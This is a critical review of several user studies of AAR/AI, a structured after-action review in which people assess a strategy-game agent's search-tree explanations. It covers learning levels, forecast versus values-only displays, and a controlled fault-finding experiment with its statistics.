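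Only 10 of the 750 remarks were judgements of quality, although the researchers had kept that category because assessment requires such judgements. The count is probably low because the table leaves out the two questions about whether the student would let the agent decide. Mai and colleagues do not report how many students said yes to these questions, so the results lack the answers closest to the purpose of the review.

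### Levels of learning

The researchers also graded the students' understanding with Bloom's taxonomy, a scale teachers use to describe how well someone has mastered a subject. It has six levels: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. Recalling that banelings counter marines would be level 1. Judging that buying banelings was a good decision because of the damage they did to a base is level 5. One student reached level 6 by proposing that the agent save a few minerals every round instead of saving them all in one.

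All eleven students reached level 5, evaluation, at least once, and all but one reached level 6. The researchers were most interested in level 5 because judging an agent is a kind of evaluation.

These results are less impressive than they sound. At each of the eight stops, the facilitator asked the students whether they would let the agent decide and what they would change. These questions call for evaluation and new ideas, so a student had many chances to reach the top levels and needed to succeed only once. The grading also did not depend on being right, so a student who called a sound purchase bad and gave a reason would still reach level 5.

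Dodge and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the 2021 report. They write that the study examined the depth and breadth of the students' mental models, their internal pictures of how the agent works, but showed "little to nothing" about whether those models were accurate or useful. In their retrospective of the same year, they still suggest that the variety of perspectives may have been key to the high Bloom levels. That is hard to establish here, because both measures come from the same students' responses to the same questions.

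### A plan the agent could not have had

Several students were sure that the agent was following a long-term plan, but the researchers could tell that they were wrong, because the agent looked only two rounds ahead and searched afresh at every decision point. One student said, "I feel certain that the friendly's trying to destroy the bottom nexus." Another described "a whole game plan from the beginning", pointing out that the agent had started adding troops in the bottom lane early.

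Such claims may have been reasonable descriptions of the agent's behaviour. The leaf evaluator had learned from complete games, so its estimates could favour the same lane round after round, making the purchases look like a long-term plan. A student who expected more troops in the bottom lane might have predicted well. The mistake was to think the agent had committed to a plan. It could change lanes as soon as its estimates changed, which matters to someone deciding whether to leave it unsupervised.

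The questions probably encouraged this mistake. Each covered three rounds, one more than the agent's search covered, and the students had to give a single explanation of why those rounds had gone as they did. A plan is an obvious way to explain three decisions together. The students also saw a tree for only one of the three rounds, so they had to supply the reasons for the other two themselves.

The display and the game may have contributed too. The green numbers traced a path from purchase to reply to purchase, which is easy to read as a plan, although the agent would recalculate it before the next round. The paper tree did not show the health of the bases, so the student who was certain about the bottom nexus could not have used it to check that belief. In Tug of War, a building keeps producing troops for the rest of the game, so the agent can seem to be still focusing on a lane after it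 has stopped investing there. Nobody has tested which of these mattered most.

One student, an experienced player, said that a strategy is made up of smaller tasks and decisions, and that "not being able to see this" led to less informed guesses about what the agent would do next.

The researchers treated such stories inconsistently. The student who spoke of a whole game plan also made the remark about saving minerals for immortals, which Mai and colleagues quote as useful self-explanation. In both remarks, the student gives the agent an aim that could extend over many rounds. The researchers could tell that an explanation was false only when it clearly went beyond what the agent could compute.

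### Estimates without reasons

The students also disagreed about the estimated chances of winning. Mai and colleagues compare the leaf evaluator's estimates to axioms and the values minimax derives from them to theorems. Anyone who accepts the estimates at the bottom of the tree has to accept the choice at the top. But the tree showed no reasons for the estimates, which came from a neural network.

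Some students accepted the estimates in the tree without questioning them. One said of the agent's purchases that "those are the ones with greater scores", and guessed that this was why the agent had chosen them. The guess was correct, because the agent always picks the purchase with the highest estimated value. But the agent would do this even if every estimate were wrong, so the guess didn't help in judging the agent.

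Others were not satisfied. One wanted an "easy way to say why it came up with these numbers". Another thought the agent's decisions did not follow the diagram. The two most critical students both had experience with real-time strategy games. One saw that the agent valued a baneling above a marine and objected that "there's clearly a better answer".

The researchers suggest that experience may lead people to reject the estimates. This makes sense, because experienced players can compare the agent's estimate of what a baneling is worth with their own opinion, which beginners are less likely to have. Still, the evidence for this comes mainly from two people.

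It is also unclear who was right, because nobody checked the disputed estimates. The sceptics may have had good grounds, since the agent was apparently losing and later studies of the same kind of agent found many faulty predictions. But good players also dismiss strong moves that look unfamiliar. The study therefore shows only that people reacted differently to the same numbers.

The display made it easy to trust the estimates or to doubt them. It gave them to five decimal places, which suggested a precision that nobody had established, and nothing prompted trusting students to question them. It also gave a single figure for each purchase, without showing which base the agent expected to destroy or lose, so doubtful students had no way to find answers to their questions.

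Another problem was that the tree included only the four purchases the agent rated highest. If a student's preferred purchase was missing, the student could not tell whether the agent had given it a low value or had never examined it. The student who objected to the baneling also doubted that these were the best four, and asked for every possible action and outcome, which would have been far too much to print. The other experienced critic wanted to see the worst option next to the best. Seven students were happy with the size of the tree, three wanted a larger one and one wanted a smaller one.

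A less experienced student complained instead that the information "didn't always line up with what occurred" and so gave a false idea of what the agent was doing. Some of this was probably a misunderstanding, since the tree showed the most damaging enemy replies, not the most likely ones. The researchers had introduced the tree as "a diagram of decisions", which does not distinguish a worst case from a forecast. The student was still right to compare the tree with the game, and the second study examined more closely what such comparisons can reveal.

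### Cards, memory and repetition

The students disagreed about the index cards. One liked being able to "go back and see what mistakes we did". The experienced player who had asked to see the worst option thought the cards were unnecessary and was "fairly confident in my ability to remember what occurred".

Nobody tested the students' memories, so this confidence may have been justified. It is still risky in a review because hindsight can distort memory, and the procedure gave the students little reason to check theirs. They could look back at their cards, but none of the standard questions required it. They also wrote each card just after describing the same rounds aloud, so writing the cards could easily have felt like doing the work twice.

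Some students found the whole procedure repetitive. One said, "Some of this stuff kind of repeats." At every stop, the facilitator gave the student seven questions or requests, including two about why things had happened and two about permission. The student also filled in a card. Over eight stops, that comes to 56 answers and eight cards in about 50 minutes.

Mai and colleagues suggest letting assessors decide where to pause, as Penney and colleagues had done. This would reduce the repetition, but Penney's students had missed events that mattered to them. Assessors cannot choose to stop at a mistake they have not noticed. Fixed stops make them examine decisions that look unremarkable, which is partly why fixed stops are tedious.

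### Whether the review helped

Most of the evidence that AAR/AI helped comes from what the students said afterwards. Many said it had kept their thinking organised or logical. One said that it "definitely directed me towards what I should be paying attention to", and another that breaking the questions down made the game easier to follow. Some had also begun to examine their own thinking. One student, prompted by the question about changes or a similar one, wondered whether "my own decision" was better than the agent's.

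Only one student said the process had not helped. This student claimed to understand the agent's behaviour already from playing strategy games. The claim could be true, but knowing what a good player would do is different from knowing how this agent decides, and people who confuse the two are among those a review should help most. The study did not measure accuracy, so the researchers could not tell whether this student understood the agent better than the other ten or was just more confident.

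The favourable answers also need some caution. The facilitator asked each student whether "the process of the questions I asked you" had helped, and it is awkward to say no to someone who has just spent an hour asking you those questions. The study had no comparison group, so students who watched the same game and studied the same trees without the questions might have felt as well organised and understood the agent as well.

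The students were also not ideal judges of the agent, since fewer than half had played real-time strategy games for ten hours or more. Mai and colleagues point out that inexperienced students still got through the review comfortably and produced their own explanations. That shows the procedure was usable, but a beginner may find it easier to explain a purchase than to recognise a bad one. One of the more encouraging signs was a large drop in how often a student asked for clarification as the session went on, but the researchers could not tell whether the student had come to understand the explanations or had given up.

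## The second study: what assessors can check when they see the agent's forecast

All eleven students in the first study saw the same kind of tree, so nobody could tell whether its forecasts helped them more than a list of purchases and their values would have. Dodge and colleagues compared the two displays in a second study with 22 new students. They randomly assigned eleven to a model-based explanation, which included predicted futures, and eleven to a model-free one, which showed only actions and values. Both groups used AAR/AI, so the study compares the displays and does not test the review itself.

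### Two displays of one agent

The students watched a game that the agent won at decision point 37. They reviewed seven decisions (6, 7, 11, 17, 20, 26 and 36), which the researchers had chosen for their large effect on the outcome. Reviewing each decision took about ten minutes, not counting the replay, and only two of those minutes were for the display.

Software replaced the paper drawing and addressed several complaints from the first study. The game states now included the troops on the map, the pylons and the health of the bases. Bars on each purchase showed which base the agent expected to decide the game, and how. The tree opened with five purchases instead of four, and students could add more. But the researchers also cut the enemy replies shown for each purchase from four to one, keeping only the reply the agent rated most damaging.

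The values-only group saw just the current state and the row of purchases below it. Both displays came from the same agent, so differences in the students' remarks cannot be due to one agent playing better, or more conventionally, than another.

This control also means that the study can show what happens when forecasts are missing from a display, but not which type of agent is easier to judge. The values on the shorter display apparently came from the agent's search. A model-free agent would have had to estimate them without searching, and would probably have bought different things.

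The values-only group still had some information about the future. The outcome bars were part of the purchases, so this group apparently saw them too. One member wrote that the agent "doesn't appear to consider killing bottom lane to be an avenue to victory", which sounds like a reading of those bars. But the group lacked the predicted states, which assessors could check against the next round of play.

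### Statements that drew on the display

The researchers searched the students' written answers for *explanation-informed statements*. Dodge and colleagues define these in their retrospective as statements that draw on the explanation and concern the agent's reasoning at a decision point. They exclude mere descriptions of the agent's behaviour, opinions about how it should behave and speculation that doesn't use the display. The researchers divided the statements into three kinds.

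| Kind of statement | Example | Values only | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation: repeats what the display shows | The agent bought a baneling "predicting that the opponent marines would increase" | 7 | 23 |
| Inference: interprets or judges it | The agent is working out "how to win the game in the shortest number of rounds" | 9 | 16 |
| Fault report: identifies a flaw in the reasoning, or finds the explanation confusing | "Prediction of marines was wrong" | 4 | 9 |
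| Total | | 20 | 48 |
| Students with at least one statement | | 5 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

Most of the difference comes from how many students used the display at all. Students who made at least one such statement averaged 4.8 of them in the forecast group and 4.0 in the values-only group. Fault reports made up about a fifth of the statements in both groups. The forecasts may have led more people to refer to the display, but there is no sign they made people especially inclined to find fault.

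The published figures do not show what share of all answers drew on the display. Dodge and colleagues count 132 responses, which is 22 students times six questions (what happened, what was good, bad and interesting about it, why it happened, and what to change). But the students answered these questions at each of seven decision points, which would make 924 responses if nobody skipped any, and the researchers' chart includes statements from all seven points. They also write that 50 responses passed their filter, although the table has 68 statements, perhaps because some responses contained more than one.

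*Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI* (Dodge, 2022), a dissertation that includes the study, repeats the figure of 132 without explaining it. Perhaps the researchers pooled each student's seven answers to a question. The choice of denominator matters because 50 responses are 38% of 132 but 5% of 924. The comparison between groups is more reliable, since both had the same number of students and the same questions.

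Even that comparison favours the forecasts, because a display with more predictions gives people more to write about, and more that can turn out to be false. The filter may have widened the gap, because the researchers kept only answers that clearly showed the student had used the display. An answer that mentioned a predicted marine would meet that standard, but a student who carefully compared five values and then wrote "good choice" might have been excluded.

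The sample is also too small for a useful statistical comparison, as Dodge and colleagues acknowledge. The 68 statements are not independent, since one talkative student can contribute many. If we count students instead, the comparison is ten of eleven against five of eleven. Random assignment would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 6% of the time even if the display made no difference.

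Statements counted whether or not they were true. The inference in the table is probably false, because the agent looked only two rounds ahead and its training did not reward quick wins more than slow ones. Another student in the forecast group wrote that the agent "Plans to distract Enemy AI in bottom lane". Evidently, students who saw forecasts still imagined plans, as students in the first study had.

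### Refuting a prediction and disputing a choice

The content of the fault reports is more informative than their number. In the values-only group, three students wrote four reports, all criticizing the agent's strategy. Three of the reports were about the same event, the agent's failure to spend its money at decision point 36. In the fourth, a student pointed out that the base in the bottom lane was much weaker and asked, "Why not commit to destroying it?"

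Some students in the forecast group made similar objections, but others compared a specific prediction with what happened. One wrote, "Only 2 immortals were created. Prediction of marines was wrong", and later noted that a prediction had been correct. A student in the first study had made the same kind of check aloud. The student listed the enemy's purchases of marines and a baneling, then concluded that "so far, it's going as predicted".

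Dodge and colleagues explain the difference by again comparing the leaf values to axioms and the agent's choice to a theorem. Minimax is simple arithmetic, so assessors should look for errors in the premises. The researchers call only the leaf values axioms, but the predicted states are also premises, because they come from a learned model that can be wrong. The tree therefore contains three kinds of claim, and each must be refuted differently.

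| Claim | What would refute it | Who could see the claim |
|---|---|---|
| These two purchases lead to this state | Both players make those purchases and a clearly different state follows, or the predicted state breaks a rule of the game | Forecast group only |
| The agent has a 70% chance of winning from this leaf | Results from many similar positions, or a clear conflict with the state at the leaf | Forecast group only |
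| This purchase is the best one available | A purchase that is really better | Both groups |

A single game cannot refute the second claim, because an agent with a true 70% chance of winning still loses three games in ten. The third is also hard to refute, because an assessor who prefers another purchase would need to know what would have followed from it, and the game never shows that. The first claim is the easiest to test, but the values-only group could not see it, because they were shown the agent's conclusions without the reasoning behind them. One member of that group was "not 100% sure" that the display fully reflected the agent's decisions, and was right to doubt it, because the researchers had hidden most of the tree.

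The forecast group could follow the agent's reasoning to the leaves of the tree, but could not tell how the agent arrived at the percentages there. One member asked, "Where does the % come from?", a complaint that also came up in the first study.

Dodge writes that falsifying the agent's theory means discovering a flaw in its reasoning. For the first claim, this is true only if both players made the purchases that the forecast assumed. The agent normally makes the purchase assumed for it, because the display's best line starts with the purchase it chose. But the purchase assumed for the enemy is only a worst case, which the enemy may not make.

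Several of the reports that Dodge and colleagues offer as refutations are about the enemy's half of the forecast. One student thought the enemy had "outsmarted" the agent by sending marines and banelings when the agent had expected only marines. Another wrote that the agent had fortified the bottom lane "assuming an attack", but the attack came in the top lane. In both cases the enemy made a different reply from the one shown, so play never tested the forecast. Reducing the displayed replies from four to one probably made this misunderstanding more likely, because a single reply looks like a prediction of what the enemy will do.

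Such mismatches can still help an assessor, especially when they recur. The second student also found it interesting that the agent "keeps assuming an attack on the bottom". An agent that repeatedly defends against an attack this opponent does not make may be wasting money. The values-only display omitted the enemy's replies, so it could not have shown this pattern.

A forecast that breaks the game's rules is the clearest kind of error, because it is wrong whatever either player buys. Assessors could spot such errors because the new display included the health of the bases, but none of the fault reports that Dodge and colleagues quote describes one. They quote only some of the nine reports, so the others may. The evidence shows that forecasts gave assessors specific claims to check, but it is much weaker evidence that they checked them correctly.

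### What people did with the tree

The researchers also watched screen recordings of 21 students; the remaining student's file was corrupt. The researchers' published lists cover 20 of the 21. Ten students, five from each group, only panned and zoomed around the tree.

The other five in the values-only group widened the tree by adding 155 purchases in total. They also dragged boxes 17 times, presumably to compare purchases. One assessor, for instance, grouped several purchases that put three to five marine buildings and one or two baneling buildings in the top lane.

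The five active students in the forecast group widened the tree 68 times, adding one box each time. They deepened it 50 times, each time opening the predicted future below a purchase and adding five boxes. In total they brought up about 318 extra boxes, twice as many as the other group. One student accounted for 46 of the 68 widenings and 20 of the 50 deepenings. Four of the five opened the futures of the agent's top few purchases until the screen was full, then scanned up and down.

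Dodge and colleagues conclude that the opening display matters a great deal, because half the students never saw anything else. They suggest filling the screen from the start. The fault reports support their conclusion about the opening display. They quote three students who compared the agent's predictions with its play, and two of them did so without opening a branch, because the agent's best line was already open.

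That line was also the only one students could check against the next round. All 50 deepenings were of purchases that the agent had ranked second or lower. The agent did not make those purchases, so nobody could compare their predicted futures with what happened. A student could still check them for broken rules or weigh one option against another.

Time was short and some participants could not read the display easily, so the ten who only panned and zoomed may not have lacked curiosity. One participant in the forecast group, who opened only a few branches, "didn't explore all parts of the explanations" and could not match the shapes to the unit types. Another found the boxes so far apart that moving between them took time. More boxes would make both problems worse. Khanna and colleagues warn that looking for a fault in an explanation that is too complete can be like looking for a needle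 in a haystack.

### An objection the tree could not answer

A student in the values-only group asked about decision point 36, "Why didn't AI use all remaining resources?" Another thought it unreasonable to buy no buildings with so few rounds left and no reason to save for a pylon, and guessed that the agent had "a bias introduced on how many buildings it can buy at a time". A student who could see the forecasts also complained about unspent minerals.

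The objection makes sense, since money has no value once the game is over. It was hard to answer because the students and the agent divided up the options differently. The students separated purchases that spend everything from those that hold something back. To the agent, a purchase is a list of how many of each building to buy. It may well evaluate purchases that use up all its minerals, but it does not treat them as a group.

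The students claimed that at least one way of spending everything was better than what the agent did. There may be hundreds of ways to do so, and showing one of them on the display would not have been enough to check the claim. An assessor would need to see all of them with their values, or at least the best one. Dodge and colleagues therefore suggest a search tool that lets people ask for every purchase of a kind that interests them.

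The agent's training may explain this. Lam and colleagues show a position in which the agent gave each of its 22 leading purchases a 100% chance of winning. The agent has no reason to prefer spending to saving there, because every win earns the same reward. At decision point 36 it was one round from victory, so it may have been indifferent then too. Nobody checked, but nearly identical values for several purchases would have been a clue, and both groups could see the values. If this explanation is right, the students had noticed something odd that didn't reduce the agent's chance of winning.

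### How hard the work felt

At the end of the session, 15 of the 22 students completed the NASA Task Load Index (TLX), a questionnaire about how demanding a task was. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* describes the 16 experiments it was based on, in which people rated ten factors related to workload during tasks ranging from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulations. The final version has six scales. According to HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), three concern the demands on the person (mental, physical and temporal, meaning time pressure) and three how the person interacts with the task (effort, frustration and performance).

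NASA calculates an overall score as a weighted average of the six scales. Many researchers leave out the individual weights, as *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) points out, and use the "raw" index. Dodge and colleagues instead report a median for each scale.

| Group | Mental demand | Physical demand | Time pressure | Performance | Effort | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values only | 14.5 | 1 | 13 | 13.5 | 15.5 | 3 |
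| Forecasts | 11 | 3 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 9 |

The values-only group reported more mental demand and effort than the forecast group, but much less frustration. This may be because the values-only students had to work out for themselves what might follow from each purchase, while the forecast group could read it from a display that was harder to use.

Dodge and colleagues interpret the results with cognitive load theory, which distinguishes the work a task itself requires, extra work that helps a person learn, and extra work that only gets in the way, such as repeatedly looking up what a symbol means. They suggest that too much load, especially the unhelpful kind, caused the frustration. The complaints about shapes and distances fit this explanation, although a student in the values-only group also complained about the shapes.

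The frustration scale cannot confirm this interpretation. It is a single question about how "insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed, and annoyed" the person felt, and the students were rating the whole session. Someone in the forecast group may have been annoyed by the layout, or by an agent whose predictions kept failing. More effort is also not necessarily bad, because the review's questions are supposed to make people think.

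The performance scores are also hard to interpret. On the standard form, this scale runs from good to bad, so medians of 13.5 and 14 would mean that both groups thought they had done rather poorly. But Taylor (2026), in *Tipping the Scales*, found that the reversed scale confuses people and leads to wrong responses, so some students may have marked the opposite of what they meant.

Dodge and colleagues do not say how many of the 15 respondents belonged to each group. If the students marked whole numbers, the half-points in the values-only medians mean that an even number of that group responded. The split could have been eight and seven, or four and eleven. With so few people, one or two different answers could move a median by several points.

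## The controlled experiment: 65 people with and without the review

Khanna and colleagues ran an experiment to find out what the review itself adds. All 65 participants looked for errors in the same agent's reasoning, in the same game, using the same display, but 33 worked with the review and 32 without it.

### Two groups, one display

The team had planned to seat participants at identical laboratory computers, but the pandemic prevented this in March 2020. Dikkala, Khanna and colleagues describe in *Doing Remote Controlled Studies with Humans* how they moved the experiment to Zoom and a web page. Each session had between one and seven participants, two on average, who joined from home on their own equipment. The researcher included short quizzes in the tutorial, with questions such as how many objects were on the left of the screen, and watched everyone's activity on a live dashboard.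 Participants saw a recorded game because a live one might have behaved differently on different computers.

After weeks of piloting, the team still "did not have high hopes", and the clarity of the results surprised them. Dropped connections and noisy homes give little reason to doubt those results, because the researchers assigned people to groups by tossing a coin, and random disturbances usually hide a difference between such groups rather than create one.

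The participants had a median age of 24. About three quarters were men and two thirds were students. The researchers excluded one other person's data because they would not pay attention.

Each session lasted two hours. In a tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes, the researcher explained the game and the display, told participants that the agent would lose, and asked them to find "problems" in its actions. The researcher gave examples but no definition, and told them, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem." Participants then watched the game at high speed. It stopped at decision points 8 and 15, and they could spend 10 to 40 minutes on each. The table shows what the two groups did at these points.

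| Stage | With the review | Without the review |
|---|---|---|
| Before the round | Predict the agent's lane and purchases | The same |
| After the round | What did the agent do? Why? What would you change? | What did the agent do? |
| Searching the display | Start with any row, but finish it before starting another | Move freely between rows |
| Reporting a problem | Mark the place, rate the problem, then write what is wrong, why, and what to change | Mark the place, rate the problem and describe it |
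| Labelling a problem | Optional | Not available |

People in the review group could look back at a finished row but could not change what they had written about it. The comparison group also had some structure, so the experiment compares a full review with a much more limited one. A group with no questions at all might have done even worse.

### Ten known faults

The researchers needed a list of errors so they could count how many people found. They wrote scripts to search the agent's trees for output that was objectively wrong, checked the results by hand and settled on ten faults, five at each decision point. Every participant's display contained all five faults for the decision at hand.

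Fault 3 is the familiar one in which a base loses most of its health in one predicted round and recovers it in the next. An assessor has to count to find fault 4. The enemy has just put up its only immortal building, and a building produces one unit per round, yet the agent predicts two immortals in the next state. Fault 1 shows up only when an assessor compares neighbouring lines of play. The agent's estimated chance of winning is above 99% in the line where it buys one marine building, but 0.1% in the next line, where it buys two.

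| Fault | What is wrong | What the researchers changed | Type, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One more marine building turns near-certain victory into near-certain defeat | Replaced a predicted win with a loss | Evaluation |
| 2 | The agent has 21 marines in a lane with four marine buildings | Set the number of marines | Transition |
| 3 | A damaged base regains health | Set its health to 20, then 100 | Transition |
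| 4 | The enemy's one new building yields two immortals | Set the number of immortals | Transition |
| 5 | The agent expects to win although its own base has no health left | Set the base's health to zero | Evaluation |
| 6 | The same purchases in the top lane lead to different numbers of marines there | Nothing | Transition |
| 7 | The agent expects to win in the bottom lane without buying anything there | Set the chances of winning by each lane | Evaluation |
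| 8 | The enemy has an immortal but no building that produces them | Set the number of immortals | Evaluation |
| 9 | The agent expects to lose although an enemy base has no health left | Set the base's health to zero | Evaluation |
| 10 | The agent gives itself a chance although its own base has no health left | Set the base's health to zero and the chance to 23% | Transition |

Faults 1 to 5 were at decision point 8 and the others at decision point 15. As the table shows, the researchers altered every fault except number 6. They did this because people in the pilots had rarely found the natural versions, some of which were very subtle. If hardly anyone in either group could find a fault, the experiment would have little chance of detecting a benefit from the review, a problem known as a floor effect.

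The researchers' word "exaggerated" describes some of these changes better than others. Setting a nearly dead base's health to zero makes an existing error more obvious, but replacing a predicted win with a predicted loss, as in fault 1, is closer to adding a new one. Khanna and colleagues disclose every alteration. When Dodge and colleagues summarise the experiment in their retrospective, however, they call the faults "naturally occurring" and don't mention the alterations.

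Some faults on the list don't break a rule of the game, either. Faults 1 and 7 are errors because similar purchases should have similar results, which is a sound expectation but not a rule. For fault 2, the researchers allow at most four marines, one from each building. Marines from earlier rounds might have survived and raised that number, though 21 is still hard to believe.

### How a report earned points

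Each fault was worth two points. A participant earned one for marking the right place on the display and one for describing the error correctly, or half a point for a partly correct description. Two researchers separately scored the same fifth of the reports, reached 80.6% agreement on the measure they used, and then split the remaining reports between them.

Many people reported the same fault several times. To avoid paying them twice, the researchers took a participant's best mark for each available point, whichever report it came from. If *S* is the sum of these best marks and *n* is the number of reports the participant submitted, then

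recall = *S* / (2 × 10) and precision = *S* / (2 × *n*).

Recall is the points a participant earned divided by the points available for ten faults. Precision is the same points divided by the points the participant would have earned if each report had fully identified a different fault.

Khanna and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary participants and three faults, A, B and C, so that six points are available.

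- Alice submits three reports. The first locates and describes B and also marks the place of C, the second locates and describes C, and the third is wrong.
- Bob submits two. One describes A correctly but marks the wrong place, and the other is wrong.
- Cindy submits four, and all of them concern B. One also marks the place of A.

| | Reports | Points | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 4 | 4/6 = 67% | 4/6 = 67% |
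| Bob | 2 | 1 | 1/6 = 17% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Cindy | 4 | 3 | 3/6 = 50% | 3/8 = 38% |

Cindy's precision is only 38%, although each of her reports at least marks the location of a real fault. One report earned all three of her points, and the other three reports repeated part of it. If she had submitted only that one, her recall would still be 50%, but her precision would be 3/2, or 150%.

This "precision" can exceed 100%, so it is closer to the number of different listed faults a person found per report than to the share of reports that were correct. Someone can score low by imagining errors, repeating a correct report, objecting to the agent's strategy, or finding a real error that is not among the ten. The last is quite possible because the agent's forecasts contained so many errors. The researchers warn against comparing their figures with those from other fault-finding research, which uses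 simpler formulas.

### More reports and more faults

The review group did better on all three main measures. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets. Effect sizes are in standard deviations, and the one for the number of reports was calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| | With the review | Without the review | Test | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
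| Reports per person | 13.2 (4.6) | 6.3 (5.1) | *t*(63) = 5.78, *p* < 0.0001 | 1.43 |
| Recall | 0.233 (0.160) | 0.080 (0.105) | *t*(55.7) = 4.55, *p* < 0.0001 | 1.12 |
| Precision | 0.179 (0.129) | 0.116 (0.121) | *t*(63) = 2.04, *p* = 0.046 | 0.51 |

On average, people with the review found the equivalent of 2.3 of the ten faults, and people without it found 0.8. The review group wrote 6.9 more reports per person and found about 1.5 more faults, or one more fault for every four or five extra reports. The comparison group needed about eight reports for each fault. Faults per report were therefore higher with the review, whereas they would have dropped by half if the review had only made people write more without finding anything new.

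The evidence for better recall is strong. The published figures give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 2.2 more faults found per person. For precision, the interval is a gain of 0.001 to 0.125, which barely excludes zero. The researchers also tested several outcomes and don't mention correcting for the number of tests. A common correction for the three outcomes in the table would require *p* to be below about 0.017, and the precision result would not meet that threshold. It is safer to conclude that the review group found many more faults and was no less precise. Khanna and colleagues go further and call the rise in both measures "a very strong improvement", because people who find more faults usually also raise more false alarms.

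Oregon State University's article about the project reports that people using the review found "far more bugs with greater consistency". They did find far more bugs, but whether they were more consistent depends on the measure. Recall had a larger standard deviation in the review group (0.160 against 0.105), but varied less in proportion to the average. The article also describes the team adding the review after people had explored freely with mixed success, whereas the experiment compared two randomly assigned groups.

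The review greatly improved the assessors' performance, but they still missed more than three quarters of the faults, even though the researchers had made most of the faults easier to see. Someone who relied on a single assessor's list would not have known about most of them.

### Six times the odds, three times the rate

Khanna and colleagues also write that people with the review were "almost six times as likely" to find any particular fault. This figure, which appears in the paper's abstract, is easy to misread. Average recall was 0.233 with the review and 0.080 without it, a ratio of only 2.9.

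The six comes from an *odds ratio*. The odds of finding a fault are the number of people who find it divided by the number who do not. If 23.3% of one group and 8.0% of the other find a fault, the odds are 0.233/0.767 = 0.304 and 0.080/0.920 = 0.087, respectively. The odds ratio is then 3.5, already higher than the ratio of the rates.

The researchers' figure of 5.9 is higher still because it averages the odds ratios for separate faults, and a fault that almost nobody in the comparison group found can have a very large odds ratio. Suppose that 6 of the 33 people with the review find a fault, and 1 of the 32 people without the review finds it. The odds ratio is 6.9, but it drops to 3.3 if one more person in the comparison group finds the fault. The odds ratio for fault 6 cannot be calculated because nobody in the comparison group found it, so the average presumably leaves it out.

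People with the review found nearly three times as many faults per person as people without it. That describes the result better than "six times as likely", which is correctly calculated but suggests that six people with the review find a fault for every one without it. For each of the ten faults, more people found it with the review than without it, so the advantage did not come from one or two easy ones.

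### Two types of fault and a probable mix-up

The researchers wanted to know whether the review helped more with one type of fault than the other. A transition fault is a wrong prediction of the next state, and an evaluation fault is a wrong estimate of who will win. The published list has five of each, but the types given for faults 8 and 10 seem to be swapped.

Fault 8 is listed as an evaluation fault, but the error is in a predicted state, where the enemy has an immortal without a building to produce it. Fault 10 is listed as a transition fault, but the error is in an estimate, since the agent gives itself a chance of winning a game it has already lost. In their case study with the same group's agent, Lam and colleagues classified the first kind of error as a transition fault and the second as an evaluation fault. They added that the second might also be a flaw in how the agent builds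 its tree, since the search should have stopped once a base was destroyed.

The results by type are unaffected if the mix-up is only in the printed list. But if the researchers also used the printed types in their analysis, each set of five faults included one that belonged in the other set. The published averages are as follows.

| | With the review | Without the review |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, evaluation faults | 0.208 | 0.075 |
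| Recall, transition faults | 0.258 | 0.086 |
| Precision, evaluation faults | 0.100 | 0.068 |
| Precision, transition faults | 0.122 | 0.078 |

Both differences in recall are statistically significant, but neither difference in precision is (*p* = 0.24 and 0.12). Both groups did slightly better on transition faults, which fits the idea that a broken rule is easier to recognise than a bad estimate. However, this is weak evidence, because one misplaced fault in each set of five could easily create or hide a gap of this size. The researchers' main conclusion, that the review helped with both types of fault, is safer. It would probably hold if any misplaced faults were corrected, because the review group did better on every fault.

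The paper has other inconsistencies. The caption to a picture of the two immortals gives the fault's number as 10, while the text and the list give it as 4. The published test statistics for recall by type are 3.04 and 4.75, but the published averages and spreads imply about 3.6 and 4.2. Sorting the faults differently in two calculations could have caused this mismatch, though that is a guess. The differences in recall are significant with either set.

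### What could have produced the difference

As Khanna and colleagues write, the only difference between the groups was whether they used AAR/AI. But their version of AAR/AI combined extra questions, a labelling box and a rule about finishing rows, and the people who used it also spent more time. The experiment didn't test any of these parts separately.

The row rule may explain much of the review's effect. The faults were spread over the display, and one was in the last of the agent's five candidate purchases. A person who moves around freely can study the first few lines, skim the others and believe the job is done. Having to declare each row finished makes this harder. The researchers had noticed in earlier work that AAR/AI seemed to make people search more consistently. They added the labels to encourage this further, citing research on how security screeners search for dangerous objects.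 If consistent searching was the main cause, a simple checklist might have worked almost as well as a review.

The forms may also have prompted people to write something even when they had not seen an error. Everyone in the review group submitted at least nine reports, while three quarters of the comparison group submitted fewer than nine. About 70 of the review group's labels marked a place as not a problem, and Khanna and colleagues do not mention removing these reports from the count. If each label belonged to a separate report, removing those reports would lower the group's average from 13.2 to about 11 and raise its precision somewhat. The review group would still have submitted many more reports than the comparison group, but the published gap may exaggerate how many more problems people believed they had found.

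The scoring is a more serious weakness. Half of the points were for describing a fault, and people in the review group answered three questions about each problem while the others wrote one description. Two people with the same understanding could therefore have earned different scores, because the longer answer was more likely to contain everything the scorers were looking for. The scorers also consulted the written answers when a participant's marks on the display were ambiguous, so writing more could help with the location point too. The three-part answers would probably also have revealed which group a person belonged to.

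This probably doesn't account for a nearly threefold difference in recall, because someone who located a fault but described it badly would still have received the location point. But the results combine the two kinds of point. Comparing location points alone would have shown how much of the advantage came from finding faults and how much from describing them.

The questions may also have worked as intended, by making people explain the agent's purchases to themselves before they searched the display, but this is untested. Prediction alone cannot explain the difference, since both groups made predictions.

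Finally, people with the review spent significantly longer at both decision points (*p* = 0.025 and 0.013). The researchers report these tests but not the average times, so readers can't calculate how many faults each group found per minute. The extra time is partly a benefit of the review if its questions kept people interested in a display they would otherwise have abandoned. But someone deciding whether to adopt the procedure would want to know whether telling people to keep looking for another ten minutes would have achieved the same.

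More comparison groups could separate these causes. One could follow the row rule without the extra questions, and another could answer the questions but search freely. A third would only have to stay as long as the review group did. A fourth group could use the review without seeing the search tree, to help test how much of the success depended on the tree. The current results cannot show this because everyone in the experiment had the tree.

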